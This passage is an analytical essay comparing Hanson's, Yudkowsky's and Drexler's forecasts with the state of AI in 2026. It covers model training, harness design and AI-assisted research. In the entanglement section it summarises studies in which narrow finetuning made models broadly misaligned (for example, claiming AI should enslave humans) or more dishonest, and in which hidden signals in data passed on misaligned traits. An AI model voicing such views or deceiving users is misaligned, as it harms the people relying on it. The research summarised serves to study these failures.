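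A trained model costs money to run on every task. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives Kimi K3's price as $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At those prices, a job in which an agent reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $7.50, and a million such jobs cost $7.5 million. Developers therefore design models to be cheap to run, much as programmers did with their programs when computers were expensive. For texts of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computing per token and 10 per cent of the cache memory that its predecessor did.

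People change a model by training it further. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro this way from Kimi K3, and the new model scored 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial certification exams, with the same number of weights, 2.8 trillion. Developers also fix bugs this way. Long training on extended tasks made two of the smaller K2 models prone to looping, so the team collected examples of the looping and trained the models to prefer other output.

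Even repeating the same training usually gives a slightly different model. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects the result. A machine that keeps four digits calculates (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 1001. Different chips add in different orders, and the small differences build up over a training run. Donaghy and colleagues removed this problem for a model with 1.6 billion weights by forcing every type of chip to use the same order, which made training somewhat slower. Anyone can now repeat a single training step and check that it matches exactly. Training can therefore be made as repeatable as compiling code, but most developers haven't accepted the loss of speed.

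Testing a model means sampling its answers. One of Hanson's readers foresaw this in 2016 when he wrote about black boxes. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 responses, a test with 1,000 responses has less than a 10 per cent chance of catching it, and a 95 per cent chance requires about 30,000 responses. Written programs also have rare failures, but a programmer who finds one can usually work out which inputs cause it. Sampling also costs money, and one collection of tests on Kimi K3 cost $2,437 to run.

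A model's tasks share most of the computing used to train it. Pretraining took most of the computing for the largest K2 model. The team then used reinforcement learning to train copies of it for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. The copies trained in parallel, and this stage took 4.7 days. In the earlier invented example, a developer stopped adding tasks to a program when adding another would cost as much as starting again. Starting again with a model means repeating the pretraining, so its developer has a strong reason to keep adding tasks.

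Decay is the least certain comparison. A model cannot rot in Hanson's sense unless someone trains it further, though its knowledge goes out of date as laws and software change. Further training is equivalent to modifying a program, and it may cause problems later. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows that training a model on documents can link two behaviours without any visible effect until later training on one brings out the other. That resembles rot, because an old change makes a new one riskier. But nobody seems to have measured whether a model's tenth round of training is harder than its first.

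### Entanglement

Engineers noticed the poor modularity of trained systems long before chatbots. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes Google's experience with programs that combine many input signals into a prediction. If the typical values of one signal change, the best weights for all the others may change too. The paper sums up this problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and calls it *entanglement*.

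Sculley and colleagues give the example of a company that switches to a new product numbering scheme and, to ease the transition, feeds both old and new numbers to its model. The model keeps relying on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the predictions go wrong. In a written program, compilers and related tools can list every part that depends on a piece of code. Sculley and colleagues found that tools for tracing dependencies on data were far rarer.

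They also warned against training a second model to correct the output of the first. Any improvement to the first model can then make the combination worse, because the second has learned to correct the old errors. When several models are stacked this way, engineers can't improve any one of them alone. Programmers have a similar problem when other code comes to rely on a bug.

Language models have the same problem with their behaviours, because training for one task moves weights that other tasks also use. The best-known demonstration is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. As expected, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent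 of the time. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. About 20 per cent of the answers were harmful, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after training was about 50 per cent.

The control experiments suggest why this happened. Training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a class. The code was identical in the second case, so its content cannot be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues think the intent implied by the examples matters. Later researchers found internal features that this training strengthens, including one for a "toxic persona", and reduced the misbehaviour by suppressing such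 features. Developers can therefore adjust a behaviour after noticing it, though a feature is still very different from a line of code that states a rule.

Training data that looks harmless can give a model extreme views. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose, all of which passed OpenAI's moderation checks. When asked open questions about various social groups, the trained model gave extreme answers 28 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original. Left-leaning answers moved the model's views the other way on many topics. The model's accuracy on a test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original's, so a developer who checked only for lost ability would have missed the change.

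Reading a model's training data gives people little help in predicting its behaviour. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used a search to produce 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets, each of which caused one of eight unrelated behaviours. Machine-learning researchers correctly picked the behaviour a dataset would cause 63 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. A leading language model was right 86 per cent of the time on the same datasets, so the effects aren't random. Ye and colleagues also report a real case in which business-skills data made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which Anthropic discovered only after releasing the model.

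Training data can change a model's behaviour without containing anything a human reader would recognise as the cause. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could also become misaligned.

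Changing one behaviour of a trained model does not always change all the others. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, the model's answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Betley and colleagues cite a test in which the broad effect appeared only when insecure examples made up at least 75 per cent of the training mix. The clearest counterexample comes from the K2 team, which combined the weights of its five specialist copies into one model in a few minutes. The merged model kept most of what each copy had gained, which would not have happened if every change disturbed every other.

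Trained models therefore have some modularity, but nobody designed it or can look it up. A programmer who edits a sound driver can check in advance which other code calls it, whereas a developer who trains a model on sales advice finds out only afterward what else changed.

### Would brains have been the better guide?

Hanson used his theory of brain code to predict how code written by programs would differ from code written by humans. The theory fits trained models better than it fits most software.

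| Brains, as Hanson describes them | Trained models |
|---|---|
| Dense connections, hard to split into useful parts | Similar |
| One system does an enormous range of tasks | Similar |
| General thinking goes step by step, with many parallel contributions to each step | Similar: models write one token at a time |
| Tolerate local damage | Probably similar: developers publish versions with heavily rounded weights |
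| No separation of hardware and software | Different: anyone with the file can copy a model to another machine |
| No separation of learning and doing | Different: the weights of most models stay fixed while people use them |

The reason for the resemblance is also close to Hanson's, that brains had little room for new code. Training faces the same limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned from 33 trillion tokens with 1.6 trillion weights, about 20 tokens per weight, so it could not simply store the text. It could reduce its errors only by finding patterns that apply to many passages. A forecaster who applied this argument to any system that learns within a fixed space would have predicted a tangled, general program that is hard to take apart.

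Human brains would have been a poor guide to how easily trained models can be copied and saved. Raising a new human takes about twenty years, whereas a copy of a trained model is ready as soon as its file is transferred. Developers can also save versions of a model throughout its training. The K2 team published 380 of these versions, called checkpoints, and anyone can go back to one and train it differently, which is impossible with a person.

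It was also hard to choose brains as the comparison in advance. In his essay on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expected brain-like code to reach computers through emulation. He mentioned learned programs in only one sentence, where he said that people generate "a few parts" of artificial code by statistical analysis of large datasets. Brains made sense as the reference class only to someone who already expected learned code to become dominant. One reader who replied to Hanson in 2016 did expect this, but the history of software up to then gave little sign of it.

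Hanson also predicted in his essay that brain code would manage broad, tangled matters that need wide context, while artificial code would handle narrow, modular details. This is a fair description of how AI agents work if a trained model takes the place of the brain.

### The ordinary software around the model

Trained models are only a partial break with earlier software because nobody uses a bare set of weights. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a *harness*, all the ordinary code that connects the model to the world. It examines about four million lines of source code from eleven harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

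*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens when a user asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The harness gathers the instructions and relevant files and sends them to the model. The model, which never opens a file or runs a command itself, replies with a request, perhaps to run the test. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, runs the command if the rules allow it, and sends the output back to the model. This repeats until the model stops making requests.

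The loop is simple, and most of the code does other things. Claude Code has seven permission modes, five methods for shortening the conversation to fit the model's memory, and a system for saving sessions. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published its source, which *SDAD* (2026) puts at roughly 512,000 lines in almost two thousand files. Liu and colleagues repeat a community estimate that only 1.6 per cent of the code, or about 8,000 lines, has to do with the AI's decisions. Sculley and colleagues guessed in 2015 that a mature machine-learning system might be at most 5 per cent learning code. Neither figure is a careful measurement, but the AI-related share of the code still seems to be small a decade later.

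Counting lines of code leaves out the weights, however. At 40 bytes a line, Claude Code's source would take up about 20 megabytes, and the largest K2 model is over 35,000 times that size. So although almost all of an agent's lines are ordinary software, almost all of its bytes belong to the trained model.

It is useful to ask which part of an AI system accounts for its performance. Barbaste and colleagues list spring 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real faults in open-source projects.

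| Harness | Approximate size | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 100 lines for the agent itself, 5,000 in all | Over 74% |
| OpenHands | 80,000 to 110,000 lines | 77.6% |
| Claude Code | 500,000 lines | 72.7% |
| Codex | 1.1 million lines | 69.1% |

The harnesses used different models and settings, so their ranking means little. But a 100-line program scored in the same range as one with a million lines, which suggests that more harness code doesn't make an agent much better at fixing faults. Most of the extra code is for safety, convenience and connections to other software. In OpenCode, another of the eleven harnesses, about three fifths of the code is for its terminal, web and desktop versions and similar clients. The ability to do the task comes mostly from the weights, so a forecaster could learn little about what agents can do by studying harnesses.

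The ordinary code around a model supplies some of the predictability that the model lacks. Nobody can prove that a model will never issue a command to delete a customer's files, but an engineer can write a rule that blocks the command and test that rule like any other code. The rule works even if someone has manipulated the model, since the model has no access to the code that enforces it. Human approval is a weaker safeguard. Anthropic found that users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests, and responded by setting boundaries within which the agent can work without approval.

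Harnesses also develop much as other software does. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of eight of them three months apart and found a lot of copying. Codex had adopted the exact names that Claude Code uses for its hooks (points where users can attach their own commands) and had added a tool to import Claude Code users' settings and sessions. This is how Hanson expected innovations to spread among competitors. Contrary to the long trend towards reused code, none of the eleven harnesses runs on a general-purpose framework for building agents, although many such frameworks exist.

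Model developers have adopted old software engineering habits, such as numbering versions, logging every training run and testing each new version for regressions. When DeepSeek replaced V3 with V4, it kept the mixture-of-experts design but changed other parts, such as how the model refers back to earlier text. It then pretrained new weights on 32 to 33 trillion tokens. The design continued with new weights, much as Linux has continued with most of its original lines replaced. Developers can also keep the weights and train them further, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maintainers of written programs likewise choose between editing existing code and rewriting it.

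A model can be easy to swap, like a well-designed module, but it may not work equally well in every harness. It takes in text and produces text, and many harnesses let the user switch between models from different companies. Databricks' Omnigent also treats whole harnesses as interchangeable parts. But when the K2 team tested its merged model, unfamiliar harness formats caused trouble, and the model needed another round of training to fix this. Someone who swaps the model in a working product may not have to change any code, but still has to test the whole product again, because any of its behaviour may have changed.

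## How the forecasts compare with AI in 2026

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler, who was then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, all described the shape AI would take before large language models became useful, so their forecasts can now be checked against events. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject on their blog in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. The published record runs to about 700 pages. In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn picked out statements from it that could be tested against fifteen years of evidence, and judged them in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

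The debate was about foom, which Yudkowsky expected to take weeks or hours. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster, but he thought the AIs, their owners and the businesses around them would speed up together. Both thought this would probably happen this century, and neither claimed to know the decade.

### Drexler's services

*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019) sets out its argument as a series of questions and answers. It argues that AI systems come from research and development, and that they are services because they perform tasks for someone. Over time, they will automate more and more of the tasks people do. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI will come to automate the work of producing AI. Better AI then improves the process of developing AI, until developers can quickly produce a service for any task that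 anyone wants done.

Suppose a hospital wants software that sorts X-rays by urgency. In Drexler's picture, one service gathers suitable data, another trains a system, and a third tests it. No system in this chain needs to know everything or have goals beyond its own task, but the industry as a whole is still general because it can build any missing piece. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services", and said that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

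In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) criticised studies of superintelligence for usually imagining a mind inside a rational agent pursuing a goal, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. In the talk transcribed in EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he called many kinds of agents useful products of the technology rather than its centre. The future he described looks much like today's software industry with the programmers automated.

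| Feature | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Drexler | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mostly narrow programs | A system that can do one hard human job can learn many | Many services for different tasks | Fairly clear: the leading models are broad |
| Lumpiness | Thousands of small insights, a few large | About ten deep insights, perhaps one or two | — | Unclear on insights; clear that computing power mattered a great deal |
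| Concentration | Improvements spread, so nobody gets far ahead | One project pulls away from the world | — | Nearer to Hanson, with far fewer competitors than in ordinary software |
| AI's part in building AI | The whole economy improves together | One AI rapidly improves itself | AI takes over research task by task | Nearest to Drexler so far |

### One model or many

Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced at the start of October 2026, shows how broad a single model has become. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google reported that Argon had the best or joint-best score on tests of long programming tasks, office automation, understanding long videos and repairing security holes. Google also had Argon agents rewrite part of a video decoder and change how its data centres use memory, which freed more than 300 tebibytes.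 Someone who expected narrow software would have forecast a separate product for each of these jobs.

Google also makes specialised models, and Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini* lists Veo for video, Lyria for music, Genie for interactive worlds and Gemini Robotics for robots. These models differ in what they produce, and none specialises in a profession such as tax or law. The four versions of Gemini 4 differ mainly in speed, cost and strength at research. Even a specialised model can do tasks outside its speciality. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that Veo 3 could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes, although nobody had trained it on those tasks.

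This is evidence against Hanson's 2017 scenario of many narrow programs. The scenario fits better if one counts products, since a legal assistant and a coding assistant may be separate, fairly narrow programs. But both may send their requests to the same model, which does the work that makes them worth buying.

Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate on scope. In the debate he argued that nobody could build an AI that replaced humans only in biology research, because any AI able to do that job would have a whole mind and could learn many other jobs. He compared a machine with human ability in just one field to an economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers. In 2023, 1a3orn thought there was no good evidence on this yet. By late 2026 there is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since the best systems for programming and security are also among the best for office work.

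The models are far better at some tasks than others, though. Stanford HAI notes that Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right only 50.1 per cent of the time. A person who could do the mathematics could also read the clock. So the models are general but do not have the kind of "whole mind" that Yudkowsky described.

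Yudkowsky later claimed more credit than this. In a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said that Hanson had expected developers to need separate training for many specific domains, and that GPT-3 was simpler in design and more general than even he had argued. He remembered telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet can design cars. 1a3orn searched the book for this argument and couldn't find it. Yudkowsky clearly forecast breadth, but it is much less clear that he forecast simple designs.

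How well Drexler predicted the scope of AI software depends on which version of his model one tests. In his 2019 slides, generality came from developing new services automatically. But most people with a new task in 2026 don't need a new service developed, because they send a different request to the same language model. Four years after his report, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* applied his model to large language models and described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. That fits a coding agent quite well, since its harness combines a language model with search tools, test programs and sometimes other agents. The later version fits the facts better because it allows one broad language model to provide most of the services, but it also rules out far fewer possibilities.

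### A few big insights or many small gains

In the debate, Yudkowsky estimated that about ten insights separated weak AI from superhuman AI, and at one point suggested that one or two might matter most. Hanson expected small insights to matter more, as they had in his account of Engelbart's team, and thought breakthroughs in overall design were rare. He also thought hardware mattered more than new designs. In 2011 he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously".

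The years from 2012 to 2020 went largely as Hanson's remark suggests. 1a3orn starts the story with AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Its makers wrote their code for graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network than before in a week. The computing power developers used for training then doubled about every six months, which adds up to 16 doublings, or a 65,000-fold increase, over eight years. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008 that an ordinary desktop computer of that year, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Someone who believed him would not have expected developers to need so much hardware.

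Some readers who commented on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought this gave hardware too much credit. One imagined sending either modern chips or the research papers back to 2008, and thought researchers would have made much faster progress with the papers. Another pointed out that a laptop could already run a decent language model, even if training one took a data centre, which slightly favoured Yudkowsky. A third replied that models small enough for a laptop were far worse than the best ones. The thought experiment about 2008 is a fair reminder that hardware and methods each made the other more valuable. Better algorithms have also driven much of the progress since, as McCandlish said of Anthropic's 2026 models.

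It is harder to say whether the methods came in a few large pieces. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, has described the lab's progress as cumulative. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*, he said the basic steps are still deep learning, pretraining, reinforcement learning and similar optimisation methods. Many of the improvements in Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 came from projects that started at least a year earlier and ran in parallel. OpenAI's Sam Altman likewise credited GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to a hundred little things.

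However, the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, was one simple idea with enormous effects. Reasoning models also came from a single new way of training, and Epoch AI's index has since risen more than twice as fast as before. The faster fall in pretraining loss during 2026 may come from another large step or from a backlog of small ones.

Hanson's description of how insights are distributed makes the dispute hard to settle. He said they probably follow something like a power law, with many small insights and a few large ones. If there are 1,000 insights, and the second is worth half as much as the largest, the third a third as much, and so on, the top ten supply 39 per cent of the total value. If value falls with the square of the rank, so that the second is worth a quarter as much as the largest and the third a ninth, the top ten supply 94 per cent.

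| How value falls with rank | Share from the largest insight | Share from the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1/rank | 13% | 39% |
| 1/rank² | 61% | 94% |

Both are power laws. The first matches Hanson's view, and the second is close to Yudkowsky's "about ten insights". To judge the two forecasts properly, someone would have to list the advances since 2008 and estimate how much each contributed. The advances interact so much that people could still disagree about even a careful list.

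### How many developers are near the front

Yudkowsky expected one project to get far ahead of the others. This was partly because every research group in 2008 had its own design, so he thought an improvement to one would be of little use to another. He also said that even two AIs with the same design would store what they learned in forms "written in a different language". Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in many different forms and then settle on one that later seems obvious, after which improvements are easy to share.

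AI designs did settle, as Hanson forecast. Nearly all leading developers now use transformers, and an improvement that one of them publishes usually helps the rest. This is probably his best forecast in the debate, and he based it on the history of other technologies, including steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail.

Sharing what a model has learned has been harder than sharing a design. 1a3orn gave this point to Hanson too, because people can merge some image models by averaging their weights. Several commenters disagreed. One thought it nearly impossible for two separately trained language models to exchange knowledge directly, and another would have given the point to Yudkowsky because developers mostly train each new model from scratch. A reader replied by citing research in which averaging also worked for language models, but those models had the same starting weights and early training.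 The five specialist copies that the K2 team merged also came from one pretrained model. Developers can also train one model on another's output. They can therefore transfer knowledge between models, but much less freely than Hanson's side of the argument requires.

The leading companies had similar scores in October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* gives results from Vals, a benchmark of work in finance, coding, law and tax that weights each sector by its share of the American economy.

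| Developer | Model | Vals score |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 68.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 63.1% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 58.2% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 55.0% |

The ranking of the leading developers also changes quickly. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, a Spanish report, says that in August the analysis firm SemiAnalysis had written off Google DeepMind as a frontier laboratory. Two months later Google led the Vals table, and in November Anthropic set a new record on Epoch AI's index. The best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones, so a developer with no frontier model of its own can build on a fairly recent open-weight model.

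Public scores may understate how far ahead the leaders are. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, notes that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the ones they sell. A leader could therefore widen its lead for some time before public scores showed it.

None of the leading AI developers is small. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). Yudkowsky had often spoken of a "brain in a box in a basement", though he also said he could not rule out a large agency with huge amounts of hardware. The high cost of entry also weakens forecasts based on ordinary software, where a few volunteers could start a serious competitor to a commercial product. Hanson was right that no developer would be far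 ahead of the others by 2026, but the industry has a handful of leaders rather than the large community of builders he had in mind.

### The part AI plays in building AI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has some of the best data on Drexler's idea that AI would automate research task by task. OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person and how often its agents finished it on their own. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates varied greatly by type of work.

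| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The figures for questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same study. OpenAI warns that the rates also depend on which tasks its staff choose to delegate, which may have changed as the models improved. Still, uneven rates are what one would expect if research is, as Drexler put it, a bunch of tasks to automate.

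People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited humans with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed solutions jointly with the company's Codex agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. One of these researchers thought he was still better than Codex at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.

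A test by researchers at Princeton and elsewhere supports the view that judgement is the weak point. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how the team gave frontier agents the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, but they abandoned the most ambitious within a day on the basis of poor or artificial data, and they left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers.

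### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), another Russian news report, reports that AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the lab's production code, and that the share of code changes staff handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5 to 11.9 per cent between April and September. About 88 per cent of changes therefore still needed a human. Google DeepMind also interviewed 12 senior managers and specialists and attributed Argon's above-trend results to more computing power and investment.

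At the end of November, Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* that AI's contribution to building AI was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities. But according to Xataka, he also said that the gains came largely from investments the lab had made six or seven months earlier, and that there had been no sudden big change. His position therefore seems to have shifted less in two months than the first remark alone suggests.

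The figures are consistent with both accounts. Google DeepMind's index of 92 tests rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. That is 30 per cent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so ordinary variation could have produced it. A few months of data can rarely establish a change of that size, so AI could have made a contribution that the October analysis could not detect. Each account also suited its setting, since a company has more reason to be careful about claiming acceleration in a risk assessment than in an interview about successful products.

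It may seem odd that AI can write three quarters of a lab's code without making research much faster, but arithmetic explains a good deal of this. If a share s of the work takes no time any more and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − s)

If writing code takes up 20 per cent of the work of improving a model and AI does three quarters of that writing instantly, AI removes 15 per cent of the work (s = 0.15), which makes it 1.18 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half of all the work, which includes choosing experiments and waiting for results. OpenAI has said that the supply of computing power may increasingly determine how fast its experiments run, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

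The available estimates of the pace at three laboratories differ quite a lot.

| Laboratory | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR's estimate of progress since October 2025 against the 19 months before | About 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Its own index after 1 April 2026 against before | 1.3, not significant |
| OpenAI | Its own progress since August 2025 against Epoch AI's trend for the industry | 1.2 |

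These ratios use different indexes and periods, so ranking the companies by them means little. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic, according to thezvi, though Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. The work done by OpenAI's agents grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher's day, an elevenfold increase, but the company's measured progress was only about 17 per cent faster than the industry trend. A large increase in inputs may therefore bring a much smaller increase in progress.

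The rapid, self-contained intelligence explosion that Yudkowsky forecast had not happened by December 2026. Hanson's claim that everyone would speed up together is only partly right, because a laboratory can use its best models on its own research before selling them to anyone else. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes how experts looking at the same evidence disagree about where this leads. Some take AI's use in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software, a view much like Hanson's.

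### Earlier attempts to keep score

1a3orn's test for each disagreement was which forecaster's followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Claim that Yudkowsky favoured and Hanson doubted | Who did better, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|
| Entering knowledge by hand is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, by a small margin |
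| AIs will find it hard to exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements to one AI project will not help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| The right design matters more than human knowledge | Too unclear to call |
| Simple designs will be general | Too unclear to call; Yudkowsky probably never claimed it |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, and that economic ideas that had already predicted something were safer to rely on than new theories of intelligence. The score of three to two supports this only weakly, because it is the closest result possible with five items and two of Hanson's three wins depend on the same fact, that AI designs converged.

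The item about entering knowledge by hand is especially relevant to forecasting AI from the history of software. It concerns Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team typed in millions of logically connected facts, such as that a certain person works as an engineer. Hanson thought Cyc was promising because he believed a lack of knowledge was the main reason AI systems learned slowly. He was right that knowledge mattered, since developers now train models on trillions of words of human writing. But he expected people to write that knowledge into the program, as they always had with ordinary software. One commenter argued that Hanson's admiration for Cyc shows he expected AI to need custom engineering for each skill, which would make 1a3orn's reading of him too generous.

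The evidence on whether AI needs human knowledge has been mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky cited this as support for his view. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for narrow tools to make quick progress. DeepMind's later system for StarCraft II, a more complicated game, needed human games to get started, but OpenAI's system for Dota 2 learned by playing against itself. Language models need a great deal of human writing for training.

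One reader who went back to the debate thought Yudkowsky came off better overall, despite his dismissal of large, simple neural networks, because most of his arguments could be repaired. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that a dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief about technology guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. Another reader took the dispute as a warning, writing that a prediction may have been astrology all along if people still argue seriously about whether it came true.

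The forecasters' recent comments relate only indirectly to these questions. Hanson's 2025 note on job automation supports his view of workplaces but is not about the form AI takes. Yudkowsky complained that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's loss chart, a criticism that also applies to his own forecasts.

### Why the score could still change

When a forecast is vaguely worded, people can argue either that it has come true or that it hasn't. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Altman and Elon Musk both said in the summer of 2026 that the world was already in "the singularity". It also reported that no company had achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better successors with minimal human guidance, and that humans still chose the research goals. Someone could quote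 Altman and Musk to argue that Yudkowsky's forecast has been fulfilled, or cite the rest of the article to argue that it hasn't.

A forecast of a late, sudden jump has a further difficulty, which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described with an example. Christiano, in *paulfchristiano's Shortform*, imagines that Alice expects the world to end at time 1, while Bob thinks it is equally likely to end at any moment between 0 and 1. If an observer begins by giving each view a probability of one half, then at time t, with the world still there, Bob's view has a probability of

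(1 − t)/(2 − t)

This is 33 per cent at t = 0.5 and 9 per cent at t = 0.9. Bob's view can only become less likely until the event he predicts happens. Christiano complained that people who expect a sudden takeoff don't accept the ordinary years as evidence against their view, even though their opponents had predicted gradual progress. He granted that no similar evidence could favour a sudden takeoff before it happened.

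So Yudkowsky's forecast should seem somewhat less credible now than in 2008, but how much less depends on how near AI is to the end of the process. Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the research firm Gladstone AI, for a report in October 2026, that they expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. If they are right, the verdicts on concentration and on AI's part in building AI could both change by the end of 2027.
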